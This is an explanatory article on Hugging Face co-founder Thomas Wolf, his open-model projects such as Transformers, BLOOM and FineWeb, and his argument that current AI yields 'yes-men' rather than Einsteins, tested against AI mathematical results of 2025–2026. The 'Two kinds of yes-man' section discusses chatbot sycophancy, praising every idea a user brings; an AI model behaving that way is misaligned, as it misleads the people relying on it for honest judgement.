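# Thomas Wolf on AI, scientific discovery and open models

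## Thomas Wolf's career and the open projects he worked on

Thomas Wolf is a French physicist turned software developer who co-founded Hugging Face and serves as its chief science officer. Hugging Face runs the largest website for sharing AI models and their training data. Wolf wrote some of the company's most widely used code and helped organise several large efforts to build AI models in the open. Many people outside engineering know him for arguing that AI on its current path will give us obedient assistants but no Einsteins, and that developers should let anyone download powerful models.

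Wolf graduated from the École Polytechnique, worked on lasers and plasma at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and took his doctorate on superconducting materials in Paris, at Sorbonne University and ESPCI. In *The Einstein AI model*, the essay that sets out his argument about science, he mentions that MIT accepted him for a PhD. *Thomas Wolf*, his first-person biography for the Athens festival Panathenea, also says that MIT accepted him, and adds that he did the PhD in Paris. Both accounts of the acceptance are his own. AI Engineer's *Thom Wolf*, a 2026 conference biography, describes the same path but doesn't mention MIT.

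Wolf found physics experiments too slow, so he took a law degree and spent five years as a patent attorney. Then AI start-ups he was advising showed him the mathematics of deep learning, and he recognised much of it as statistical physics under new names. In 2016 he, Clément Delangue and Julien Chaumond founded Hugging Face in New York to make a chatbot app for teenagers. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the “App Store” for Robots*, an interview from the summer of 2025, Wolf credits the company's change of course to GPT-1, an early OpenAI model that anyone could download. Investors valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023, and in September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it.

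### What a developer can open

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can write, answer and reason in text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write the probability of a text of T tokens as a product, in which each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it:

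p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters or weights, until the network assigns a high probability to real text. Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pretraining is the long first run on general data. Fine-tuning is a shorter run that adapts the model to a task or a way of behaving.

A developer can share such a system by publishing its code, weights, training data or training method, and some developers publish only some of these. Someone who has only the code can build a model but has to pay to train it. The weights alone are enough to run and fine-tune the model, but not to learn how it was made. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever else its developer withholds. A fully open model comes with its weights, data, code and method, so that others can reproduce it. Outsiders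 can use a closed model only through its developer's service.

### Code: the Transformers library

In 2018 Google published BERT, a language model that beat earlier systems on many tests of reading. Google wrote it in TensorFlow, its own programming framework, but many researchers preferred the rival PyTorch. Wolf rewrote BERT for PyTorch within weeks, and the Transformers library grew from that rewrite. The library is named after the Transformer, the network design behind BERT, GPT and nearly every language model since.

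Wolf is the first author of the paper on the library, *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019; revised 2020). The paper breaks every model into the same three parts. A tokenizer turns text into numbers. The transformer turns those numbers into representations that depend on context. A "head" turns the representations into the kind of answer the user wants, such as a sentiment label or the next word. A user can keep the transformer, which takes a lot of computation to train, swap the head, and fine-tune the result on a small dataset.

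Laboratories had been releasing models in their own styles, so comparing two models meant learning two codebases. With the library, a user can load a tokenizer and a model in two lines of code, and switch models by changing the name in those lines. The 2020 paper describes who benefited. Researchers at New York University used the library as a common front end to fine-tune many models and compare what the models had learned. The Allen Institute for AI used the accompanying website, the Hub, to distribute SciBERT, a model for scientific text. Plotly, which makes data dashboards, wanted automatic summaries and used a ready-made summariser from the Hub without training anything. Plotly's case is probably the most telling, because the company needed no machine-learning expertise.

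The Hub held 2,097 user models when Wolf and colleagues revised the paper. Among the popular ones was DistilBERT, which the team built for the library. Victor Sanh led that work, and Wolf was one of three co-authors. They trained a small model to imitate BERT's output probabilities. It had 40% fewer parameters than BERT and ran 60% faster, and it kept 97% of BERT's score on a standard set of language tests.

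These numbers are now out of date. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) put installations at more than 3 million a day, up from 20,000 five years earlier, and compatible models at more than 750,000. (It gives roughly 1,000 models for late 2020, fewer than the paper had reported, so the two totals were presumably counted differently.) By mid-2026 the library's documentation, Hugging Face's *Transformers*, put the number of models above one million. Faster programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp now do much of the work of running models, and several of them take their definition of a new model directly from Transformers. One commenter under the version 5 announcement disliked this dependence and wanted each model's plain PyTorch code without the library around it.

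### Weights: BigScience and BLOOM

By 2021 the largest language models had become too expensive for universities, and the companies that made them mostly kept the weights private. BigScience was an attempt to build one in public. It began with Hugging Face, a group of French language researchers and a grant of time on Jean Zay, a state-funded French supercomputer. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries eventually registered, including lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists as well as programmers, and they split into 30 working groups. Not all of them took an active part, but according to Le Scao and colleagues, hundreds contributed directly to something the project released.

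The result was BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. BigScience trained it on 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Training took three and a half months on 384 graphics processors, one or two of which broke down each week.

BLOOM's results were uneven. On SuperGLUE, a set of English reading tests, it generally trailed Meta's OPT, a model of the same size, when given no worked example, and matched or passed OPT when given one. But on most of those tests, the average score across all the models without special fine-tuning was close to chance. In a wider English comparison by Stanford researchers, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 and less accurate than newer models such as InstructGPT. It wrote a correct Python function on the first attempt 15.5% of the time, compared with 28.8% for a much smaller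 OpenAI model specialised for code.

BLOOM was trained on 46 languages, but it translated some far better than others. With one example to follow, it scored 40.3 from Arabic into English on a standard scale, while M2M-100, a small dedicated translation model, scored 25.5. Between Swahili and Yoruba, both models scored under 2 and were close to useless. BLOOM had seen very little text in either language.

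One reason for the middling scores was that BLOOM was trained on too little text for its size. In 2022, while BLOOM was still training, researchers at DeepMind showed that this was true of the large models of the day, and that about twenty tokens per parameter made better use of the same computing budget. BLOOM had about two, and BigScience responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated data, which hardly changed the ratio.

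Anyone could download the weights for free, under a licence that prohibited 13 kinds of use. The model doesn't meet stricter definitions of open source, which allow no such restrictions, although the code had an ordinary open-source licence.

Wolf's role in BigScience was mostly organisational. In a speaker biography, MIT Technology Review calls him the project's initiator and senior chair. The BLOOM paper lists him among the major contributors, prompt writers and organisers, and the team deliberately placed his name last in the list of organisers. He is not listed under dataset, architecture or engineering.

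BigScience also produced T0 in 2021, a model of 11 billion parameters trained on many tasks phrased as plain-language instructions. T0 could also do tasks it had not been trained on, and it beat the far larger GPT-3 on several of them. Fine-tuning on instructions has since become routine. Wolf was one of T0's roughly forty authors. He was also one of the many authors of StarCoder, a programming model released in 2023 by a sister project, BigCode. BigCode trained StarCoder on publicly available code with permissive licences, and gave programmers a tool to check whether the collection included their work and to ask for its removal.

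Meta's Llama models outperformed BLOOM in 2023 at a fraction of its size, and Chinese laboratories later took the lead among open-weight models. Wolf told Sequoia Capital that the Chinese laboratories' lead was the most surprising development of the previous two years.

Developers tended to test their own models under flattering conditions, which made the many released models hard to compare. From 2023, the Open LLM Leaderboard put every model through the same questions in the same order. Wolf belonged to the leaderboard's group on the Hub. It evaluated more than 11,000 models, by the count in Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. Models kept getting too good for the tests, and Hugging Face switched to harder ones in 2024, as its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explained. The company retired the leaderboard in March 2025. In a post on the site, burtenshaw welcomed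 the decision because one company would no longer have to judge every model. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes the successor, in which each test hosts its own ranking. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) acknowledges that some models with excellent test scores still cannot reliably browse the web.

### Data: FineWeb

People who download a model's weights learn little about the text it was trained on, and by 2024 developers had become less open about it. When Meta released Llama 3 that April, it disclosed that the model was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens but said very little about where they came from. The same month, Hugging Face published FineWeb, a public dataset of about that size. Guilherme Penedo led the work, and Wolf is the last author of the paper, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), a position that in this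 field usually marks a supervisor.

The data comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has been copying large parts of the web since 2007. The team extracted the readable text from the pages in 96 of its snapshots, leaving out menus and other boilerplate. They then removed pages from a blocklist of adult sites. They also removed pages that a classifier did not label as English and pages with signs of low quality, such as heavy repetition, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

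Next came duplicates, since the web repeats itself endlessly and a model that reads the same page many times tends to memorise it. Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so the team used a shortcut called MinHash. The program cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words, turns every run into a number with a scrambling function, and keeps the smallest number. If two pages share a fraction s of their runs, the chance that their smallest numbers agree is also s. FineWeb repeats this with 112 functions in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The chance of catching a pair is therefore

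1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 77% for pages that overlap by three quarters and only about 5% for pages that overlap by half.

The team tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots at once, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on text with the duplicates left in. In the oldest snapshot, the procedure removed more than 90% of the text, and what it kept, much of it advertising and lists of keywords, was worse than what it removed. Good pages persist from one snapshot to the next, so they look like duplicates. The team went back to removing duplicates from each snapshot separately, which left about 20 trillion tokens.

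They could see the failure because they tested every decision by training models on the resulting data. For each proposed filter, they trained small models, with under two billion parameters, that were identical except for the data, and compared them on a fixed set of multiple-choice tests. They kept a filter if the model trained on the filtered text did better. One well-known rule, which deletes any line that does not end in a punctuation mark, raised the scores but removed about 30% of the text, so the team replaced it with their own rules, which removed less. They trained more than seventy models in all.

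The final dataset had 15 trillion tokens, and trial models trained on it beat those trained on the other large public web collections of the time. Models trained on a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, did better still on exam-style questions. To make it, the team had a Llama model grade several hundred thousand pages for educational value, trained a classifier that needed little compute to imitate the grades, and kept the 1.3 trillion tokens that passed. This raised the trial model's score on MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on the science questions of ARC from 46% to 57%. These scores are low by any current standard, but the team deliberately kept the model small because the aim was to test the data. The method has a built-in bias, because the team kept filters that helped on a handful of English quizzes, and nobody checked in the same way how they affected a model's humour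 or grasp of slang.

Wolf told Sequoia Capital that many later models, including Alibaba's Qwen series, drew on FineWeb. FineWeb2, which he also co-authored, extended the approach to more than a thousand languages in 2025.

### Method: Open-R1

Wolf traces his interest in published methods to his doctorate. Much of the best theory on superconductors was Soviet, and he had to search for it in old journals, some of it still in Russian. Computer science at first seemed far more open because everyone posted papers for free. Then he tried to reproduce a DeepMind paper and couldn't, because it left out the tricks that mattered.

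DeepSeek's R1 presented the same problem on a larger scale. The Chinese company released the model's weights in January 2025, with a report on how it had trained R1 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The central step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. DeepSeek released neither the training code nor the data. Within days, Elie Bakouch, Leandro von Werra and Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face announced Open-R1, a public attempt to supply both. Wolf's profile on the Hub, Hugging Face's *Thomas Wolf*, lists him as a member of the project's group, but this is weak evidence that he worked on it directly.

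Open-R1 planned three steps. It would first rebuild the small models DeepSeek had released, which learned to reason by copying R1's written solutions. It would then reproduce the reinforcement learning, and finally run the whole sequence from a raw pretrained model to a finished reasoner. The group completed the first step in May 2025. It published 350,000 checked solutions in mathematics, programming and science, along with a recipe that brought a seven-billion-parameter model to about the level of DeepSeek's own model of that size.

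However, the solutions came from R1 itself. Open-R1 had shown how to pass on an existing ability, which is much easier than creating one. For the second step, the group released training code and ran smaller experiments, but it did not recreate the 671-billion-parameter R1, and DeepSeek kept its original data private. The Allen Institute for AI provided a more complete public example in late 2025 with its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. According to Interconnects, a newsletter whose author works at the institute, the institute released all the data, code, weights, logs and methods.

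Hugging Face's other large contribution on method was the Ultra-Scale Playbook of February 2025, a book-length guide to spreading one training run over hundreds of processors. It draws on more than 4,000 test runs, and Wolf is the last of its seven authors. That month he also helped build Open Deep Research, an imitation of OpenAI's web-research agent made in one day. It ran on smolagents, a small Hugging Face library in which a model acts by writing and running code. It answered 55% of the questions in the GAIA test, which Wolf co-authored, against 67% for OpenAI's original. Wolf's earlier work includes tutorials on language models, the prize-winning chatbot TransferTransfo, research with Sanh on pruning unneeded weights from networks, and the textbook *Natural Language Processing with Transformers*.

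### LeRobot

In his biography for RAISE Summit, an AI conference, Wolf describes his part in Hugging Face's libraries as "creating and/or advising", which could cover very different amounts of work. Lately he has been most visible in robotics. LeRobot, which the company started in 2024, is meant to do for robots what Transformers did for text, by providing one library for the models that control a robot, the recordings used to train them and the hardware itself. Its first arm was 3D-printed and cost about $100.

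Data for training robots is scarce. Wolf told Sequoia Capital that a robot can learn a task well in one room and fail in the next, where the walls are a different colour, and that no archive of robot movements compares to the text on the web. He hopes that thousands of hobbyists recording in their own homes will supply more varied data. In the summer of 2025 he estimated that there were 6,000 to 10,000 of them. By then Hugging Face had bought the French robot maker Pollen Robotics and begun taking orders for Reachy Mini, a $300 desktop robot. Owners can program it and share its behaviours. Wolf called it a bet and conceded that nobody had yet shown that a market for such robots exists.

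## Wolf's argument against Amodei's forecast for science

Wolf's argument about AI and Einsteins began as a reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, described what AI could do for the world if everything goes right. The essay amazed Wolf when he first read it, but when he reread it a few days later, much of it seemed to him like wishful thinking.

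### Amodei's forecast

Amodei's forecast assumes a system he calls powerful AI. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments, and works alone for days or weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he set the timing aside and forecast the five to ten years after its arrival.

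Amodei bases his forecast for biology on a small number of major discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, and that these drive more than half of the field's progress. Most of his examples are tools, such as CRISPR gene editing, better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing and a way to switch on neurons with light. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He argues that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many could have been made years earlier. They often come from small projects that nobody thought promising, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Most don't depend on one another, so many copies of the AI could work on them in parallel.

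Ten times the normal rate for five to ten years gives 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the compressed 21st century. This assumes that all of biology speeds up tenfold, which Amodei justifies by claiming that nearly everything else in biology follows from the big discoveries. If the big discoveries accounted for half of all progress and only they sped up, biology as a whole would move 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would yield 55 years of progress.

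Amodei concedes that there are limits to how fast AI could speed up science. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow things down further. He therefore doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, and he calls all his predictions guesses.

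Wolf loosely paraphrases Amodei as promising "a country of Einsteins" within a year or two, and all the discoveries of the century within five to ten. Amodei wrote "geniuses", and he limited the compressed century to biology and medicine, though he extended the same reasoning to neuroscience. He also named particle physics as a field where superintelligence might add little, because physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Wolf therefore put a theoretical physicist at the centre of a forecast that is mostly about people who develop tools for biology. The technology writer Siegler, in *Artificial Iconoclasts*, repeats "country of Einsteins" as Amodei's own assertion.

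Wolf's version of the timing was closer to what Amodei later believed. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Amodei expected the country of geniuses within a year or two. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month, Amodei kept his old definition of powerful AI word for word.

### Wolf's reply

Wolf published *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025. He predicted "a country of yes-men on servers" if developers carried on as they were. His reasoning comes down to this:

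1. Rare paradigm shifts account for most scientific progress.
2. They come from people who ask new questions and doubt what everyone else accepts.
3. Developers train and test models to give correct answers to questions that somebody has already posed.
4. So models built on current lines will not produce paradigm shifts, and we will not get a compressed century.

He came to this view through his own disappointment. At school he could see where the teacher was heading and predict the exam questions. As a doctoral student he found that he was, in his words, a "mediocre researcher". He could invent only useless variations on what was already in books, and he found it very hard to question what he had learned. He told Sequoia Capital that he could prove a theorem if someone handed it to him, because he then knew that a proof existed, but that he had no idea what was worth exploring in mathematics.

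Wolf's memory of his own doctorate is weak evidence about scientists in general and weaker evidence about neural networks, but it does illustrate a real difference between solving problems and choosing them. His example from history is less convincing. He writes that Einstein failed his first attempt at the entrance exam for the Zurich polytechnic, now ETH. That is true, but Einstein was 16, about two years below the usual age, and he did very well in mathematics and in physics, the field he later changed. He failed the general part, spent a year at a Swiss school and was then admitted.

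### What counts as a paradigm shift

Wolf says he agrees with Amodei that a few discoveries matter most. He counts one or two paradigm shifts a year and calls the rest mostly noise. Thomas Kuhn, the historian who made the term famous, would have objected to dismissing the rest, since he thought routine research turns up the anomalies that start revolutions. A bigger problem is that a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense replaces the framework in which a field poses its questions. A better microscope doesn't do that, so Amodei's forecast could come true without anyone overturning a framework as Copernicus did.

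Wolf uses the term more broadly and applies it to CRISPR, which is also Amodei's favourite example. Wolf says biologists had regarded CRISPR as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, until 25 years later Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Amodei gives much the same account.

The dates are only partly right. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino's group in Osaka found odd repeated sequences in the DNA of a gut bacterium and reported that they didn't know what the repeats were for. Francisco Mojica, in Spain, studied similar repeats in other microbes for years. In 2005 he and two other groups independently noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and suggested that these sequences were part of an immune system. Researchers at the food company Danisco confirmed this in 2007 by showing that bacteria that had picked up a piece of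 a virus's DNA could resist that virus. In 2012 Doudna and Charpentier showed that Cas9, a protein from this system, cuts DNA wherever a matching piece of RNA guides it. A Lithuanian group reached a similar result that year. Other researchers were using Cas9 to edit human cells by early 2013, and Doudna and Charpentier won the Nobel Prize in 2020.

The 25 years run from the first sighting of the repeats to the cutting tool. For most of that time nobody knew that CRISPR was an immune system. Only five years separate the proof of immunity from the tool, and biologists spent them working out how the parts fit together. This weakens Amodei's argument, because he uses the long delay as evidence that smarter people would have got there much sooner. They might have done some of the work sooner. Mojica found the match with viruses by comparing sequences in databases, which a machine does well, but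 the rest of the work needed a laboratory.

The CRISPR example weakens Wolf's argument more. Biologists were right that CRISPR is an immune system, so nobody had to ask whether they had been wrong about it. The question of how to cut genomes at chosen places wasn't new either. Biologists had wanted to do this for years and had been building custom proteins for it since the 1990s, though CRISPR worked much better. Independent groups arrived at the same ideas in 2005 and again in 2012, which also suggests that the ideas could be found once the evidence was available.

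Wolf could reply that his essay also counts applying a known thing to an entirely different purpose, and somebody did have to see that a bacterial defence might be used to edit genes. But a person can see that without defying anyone, given knowledge of both the need and the mechanism, and language models hold more of that kind of knowledge than any biologist. If "paradigm shift" covers CRISPR, such shifts may well drive most progress, but they don't require a rebel. If it covers only cases like Copernicus, Wolf can no longer count on Amodei's agreement that paradigm shifts drive most progress.

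### Whether good questions need a rebel

Even in Wolf's clearest examples, scientists broke less with existing ideas than he suggests. He writes that Copernicus put the sun at the centre "despite all his training dataset", but that dataset included the minority opinion that the earth moves. In the preface to his book, Copernicus named ancient writers who had held it.

Wolf's other hero is the Einstein of 1905, who had the "guts" to assume that the speed of light is the same in all frames of reference. Einstein actually started from two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and the speed of light in empty space does not depend on how its source moves. Together they imply that all such observers measure the same speed of light. Earlier physics gave grounds for both. James Clerk Maxwell's equations, by then forty years old, contain a single speed for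 light, and in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for an effect of the earth's motion on the speed of light and found none.

The two postulates conflicted with the ordinary way of adding speeds, which assumes that time runs the same for everyone. A physicist could escape the contradiction by giving up the first postulate, the second, or universal time. Physicists tried all three. Hendrik Lorentz kept a medium at rest through which light travels, Walther Ritz changed the theory of light, and Einstein gave up universal time. A program given enough time could have listed these options.

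This is roughly how Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* reads Amodei: "Intelligence is searching." Suppose a model hits on a great question once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that it does so at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 30,000 attempts, a small number for a country of millions. The sum is too kind to the models in one respect. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so their attempts are not independent, and if the chance is really zero then no number of copies will help.

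Wolf's position is strongest on the problem of picking out the few good questions from tens of thousands of bad ones. A new framework often looks poor by the standards of the old one, as Copernicus's system did when it predicted the positions of the planets little better than Ptolemy's. A model that has learned its standards from the existing literature might therefore generate the right question and then discard it. Wolf told Sequoia Capital that models lack a "tasteful way to ask the right question". Amodei observes that the same people make breakthroughs again and again, which suggests that taste is a skill. People can presumably train it, but the feedback is slow because a research direction may take a decade to produce results.

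Wolf overstates how much of science depends on asking the right question. In June 2025, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, he told Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*, that once someone has asked the question, "often the answer is quite obvious". But biologists asked for fifty years how to predict a protein's shape from its sequence before DeepMind found a way with AlphaFold, whose makers shared a Nobel Prize. People have also long asked how to cure cancer and prevent Alzheimer's, which are among Amodei's main targets, and those answers aren't obvious either.

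Wolf's best answer is that a goal still has to be turned into a research question. He told Sequoia Capital that he would love to see an AI propose a way to travel faster than light, but that it would first have to ask what to change in today's theory. This is fair and applies to Alzheimer's too, but asking the question is then one difficult step among several.

### Tests, training and move 37

Wolf points out that the hardest tests of the time, such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, consist of difficult questions with known answers. He used to excel at exams of this kind. He was also finding these tests less informative. Fortune reported from a London conference in May 2025 that he thought the leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that the industry could turn to tests of how models act and how well they perform in particular uses. His essay also proposes a test of originality.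 But a narrow exam measures only what the examiners chose to test, so it doesn't show that a model can do nothing else.

Wolf's claim about training is more serious, and he makes it in two ways. He told Nolan that models are "just trying to predict the most likely thing", while a great discovery or work of art is rarely the most likely one. This describes pretraining, though misleadingly, because what is likely depends on the text so far. After an account of an experiment that contradicts a theory, the most likely next sentence may well express doubt about the theory. It is a poor description of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever output passes the check, even if a person would have been unlikely to write it.

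The best-known illustration is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. It could go beyond imitating human play because DeepMind had also trained it to win.

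Wolf accepts that the move was impressive and calls it a straight-A answer to the question that the rules of Go pose. He writes that an Einstein-level achievement would be to invent Go. He applies a similar standard to mathematics. In March 2025 he was already "quite convinced" that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' work, but he said this wouldn't count, whereas proposing a fruitful new area that connects unrelated fields would.

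Move 37 seems to refute Wolf's point about likelihood, but not his point that somebody else set the target. DeepMind decided that winning was the aim, just as people write the problems with checkable answers that developers now use to train models. Inventing Go is an odd standard for science, though, because scientists don't invent the rules of nature, and many Nobel Prizes went to people who made brilliant discoveries on problems others were already working on. Wolf grants that the comparison is imperfect and that his bar is very high. An AI could greatly speed up progress in biology without meeting it.

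Wolf says models instead do "manifold filling". A manifold here is a smooth surface on which the known data points lie, and a model that has learned the surface can fill the gaps between them. He wrote that models already had all of humanity's knowledge in memory and still hadn't produced anything new by connecting unrelated facts. That claim about the record up to March 2025 can be checked, and the AI discoveries of 2025 and 2026 have tested it. If the claim is that models can't do this in principle, it is weak, because connecting two distant facts is itself a way of filling a gap.

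An older, more fundamental doubt about text prediction is whether a model trained only on text can learn what the text means. Researchers argued about this on Twitter in 2018, in what some later called the Semantics Megathread, and Wolf wrote an overview of the discussion. Ruder recommended the overview in the newsletter *Learning Meaning in NLP, Recurrence in NNs, Q&A with Yoshua Bengio* and took a middle position, that predicting text teaches a model something about meaning, but not enough. *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts how Emily Bender and Alexander Koller then developed the sceptical case in a prize-winning 2020 paper. Scholars still disagree, and *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) compares five positions they now defend. Wolf's 2025 argument doesn't depend on which position is right, because he grants that models have knowledge and can reason their way to correct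 answers.

### Two kinds of yes-man

Calling a model a "yes-man" can mean that it agrees with whoever is talking to it, which is sycophancy, or that it defers to its training data. The two are easily confused. Siegler, for example, starts his essay with the worry that models trained on the whole internet amount to "group think", and ends it by complaining that chatbots praise every idea he brings them.

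In Newsio's *Why current AI models won't make scientific breakthroughs* (2025), Wolf raises two separate objections. The first is that chatbots tend to agree with the user, and the second is that their underlying models predict the most likely next word.

Sycophancy and deference to training data can lead a model to opposite answers. If a user insists that relativity is wrong, a sycophantic model agrees, contradicting nearly everything in its training data, while a model that defers to its training data tells the user that he is mistaken. Wolf's argument depends on models having the second fault, deference. If models cannot doubt the textbooks, making them less sycophantic will only make them defend the textbooks more firmly. Most copies in Amodei's country of geniuses would also be working without a user to please.

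Sycophancy still does harm in research, because an assistant that likes every idea is useless for weeding out bad ones. Wolf told Sequoia Capital that good researchers disagree with a lot of people, and he mentioned a former professor of his who was "very not friendly". But disagreeing is easy for a model, since the web is full of people who think Einstein was wrong and models have trained on their writings too. Siegler wonders whether hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, might turn out to be useful for original thinking. They would not be enough, because Wolf says in the Newsio report that the scientist is after something "surprisingly unlikely, but actually is true", and a contrarian model would supply only the unlikely part.

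### Co-pilots, timelines and scaling

Wolf kept to this view through 2025. According to Newcomer's *Novelty and Discovery* (2025), he said at a London conference in June that even AlphaFold explores possibilities without "inventing a new way to play". Bonnie Kruft of Microsoft answered that models can process very large datasets, which lets scientists look for new patterns, whereas repeating the same operation would only turn up the same molecules. She agreed that humans would steer for now. In the autumn, *State of AI* (2025) quoted Wolf as saying models are very good at exploring around the status quo and "extremely bad at challenging the status quo itself".

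He also became more specific about what models are good for, describing them as a co-pilot for scientists. He told Sequoia Capital that once a human has picked something worth studying, AI can multiply the number of predictions by ten, a hundred or a thousand.

That is a larger concession than it looks. Suppose choosing the question takes a share q of a project's time, and AI does everything else k times as fast. The whole project then runs

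1 / (q + (1 − q)/k)

times as fast. With k at 100, this comes to about nine if the choosing takes a tenth of the time, and about two if it takes half. Human researchers with very obedient assistants could therefore get close to Amodei's tenfold, as long as they don't need long to think of questions. Slow experiments spoil the sum, since no model can make mice grow a hundred times faster, but that is Amodei's own caveat and has nothing to do with yes-men.

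Wolf and Amodei also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Amodei's forecast begins once powerful AI exists, and he allows that developers may train it differently from today's models. Wolf's forecast applies if developers continue on current trends, and he told Sequoia Capital that more opinionated models may need other ways of training. He mainly disputes the assumption that present methods lead to powerful AI.

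Wolf expects a "steady increase" rather than an "explosion" of intelligence, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Thomas Wolf*, and gives no date for human-level AI. Amodei also rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days. They differ over what more of the same training will produce. Wolf calls it a mistake to think of Newton or Einstein as "scaled-up good students", and by the same reasoning a bigger model trained in the same way would only be a better student. He argued at the Slush conference in Helsinki in late 2025 that the future of AI is small and efficient, according to The Stack's *Hugging Face's Thomas Wolf*.

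## How the argument stands against AI's scientific results

Wolf claimed that AI models had produced nothing new, and his standard for mathematics was a fruitful link between unrelated fields rather than an elegant proof. The AI results of 2025 and 2026 test both the claim and the standard. Wolf doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 results, so this section judges them by his essay as written.

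### From small improvements to famous conjectures

AI's scientific results in 2025 were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have reached any one of the results in a few months.

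Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that AI solved its first fairly famous problem in May 2026, when an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n.

In July Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician employed by Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that if a map moves points by polynomial formulas and stretches small regions by the same factor everywhere, other polynomials can undo it. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge thanked a friend for asking about the problem and a Claude model for working during the World Cup final. Anyone can check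 the counterexample by doing the algebra.

The next result is harder to classify. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians define by the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extend to complex numbers s. If the hypothesis is true, all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, would lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. The zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers deviates from its trend.

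In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line. Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离职创立Discovery Loop，AI for Science赛道爆发* (2026) reports a rise from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product of the original request. The model offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it, which Alpöge and a colleague did. Nobody had asked for this theorem, so the model did pick its own target, though it was one that number theorists had been working on since the 1940s.

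### An assumption that most experts held

In his essay, Wolf asks for a system that writes "What if everyone is wrong about this?" In October 2026, an AI showed that most specialists in algorithms had been wrong about two things.

The first concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about n³ steps. A better method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and looks for two others that cancel it. It starts with the smallest and largest candidates, moving up from the bottom of the list if the three numbers sum to below zero and down from the top if they sum to above zero. Each search takes about n steps, so n searches take about n². The 3SUM hypothesis held that no method takes n²⁻ᵟ steps for any fixed δ above zero.

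The second concerns finding the shortest route between every pair of n places on a map. The textbook method takes about n³ steps, and experts assumed that nobody could lower that exponent either. In 2014, researchers had found slightly faster methods for both problems, but the savings were too small to change the exponents.

Much of the theory depended on these assumptions. Researchers argued that another problem had no fast solution by showing that such a solution would also give a fast one for 3SUM or shortest paths.

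Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The exponents fall from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. The practical gain is negligible. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent saves a factor of

(10⁹)^0.0008 ≈ 1.017

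or less than 2% of the steps, even before counting whatever overhead the method adds. For the theory it matters a great deal, because any argument that a problem must be slow now needs another foundation if it rested on these hypotheses.

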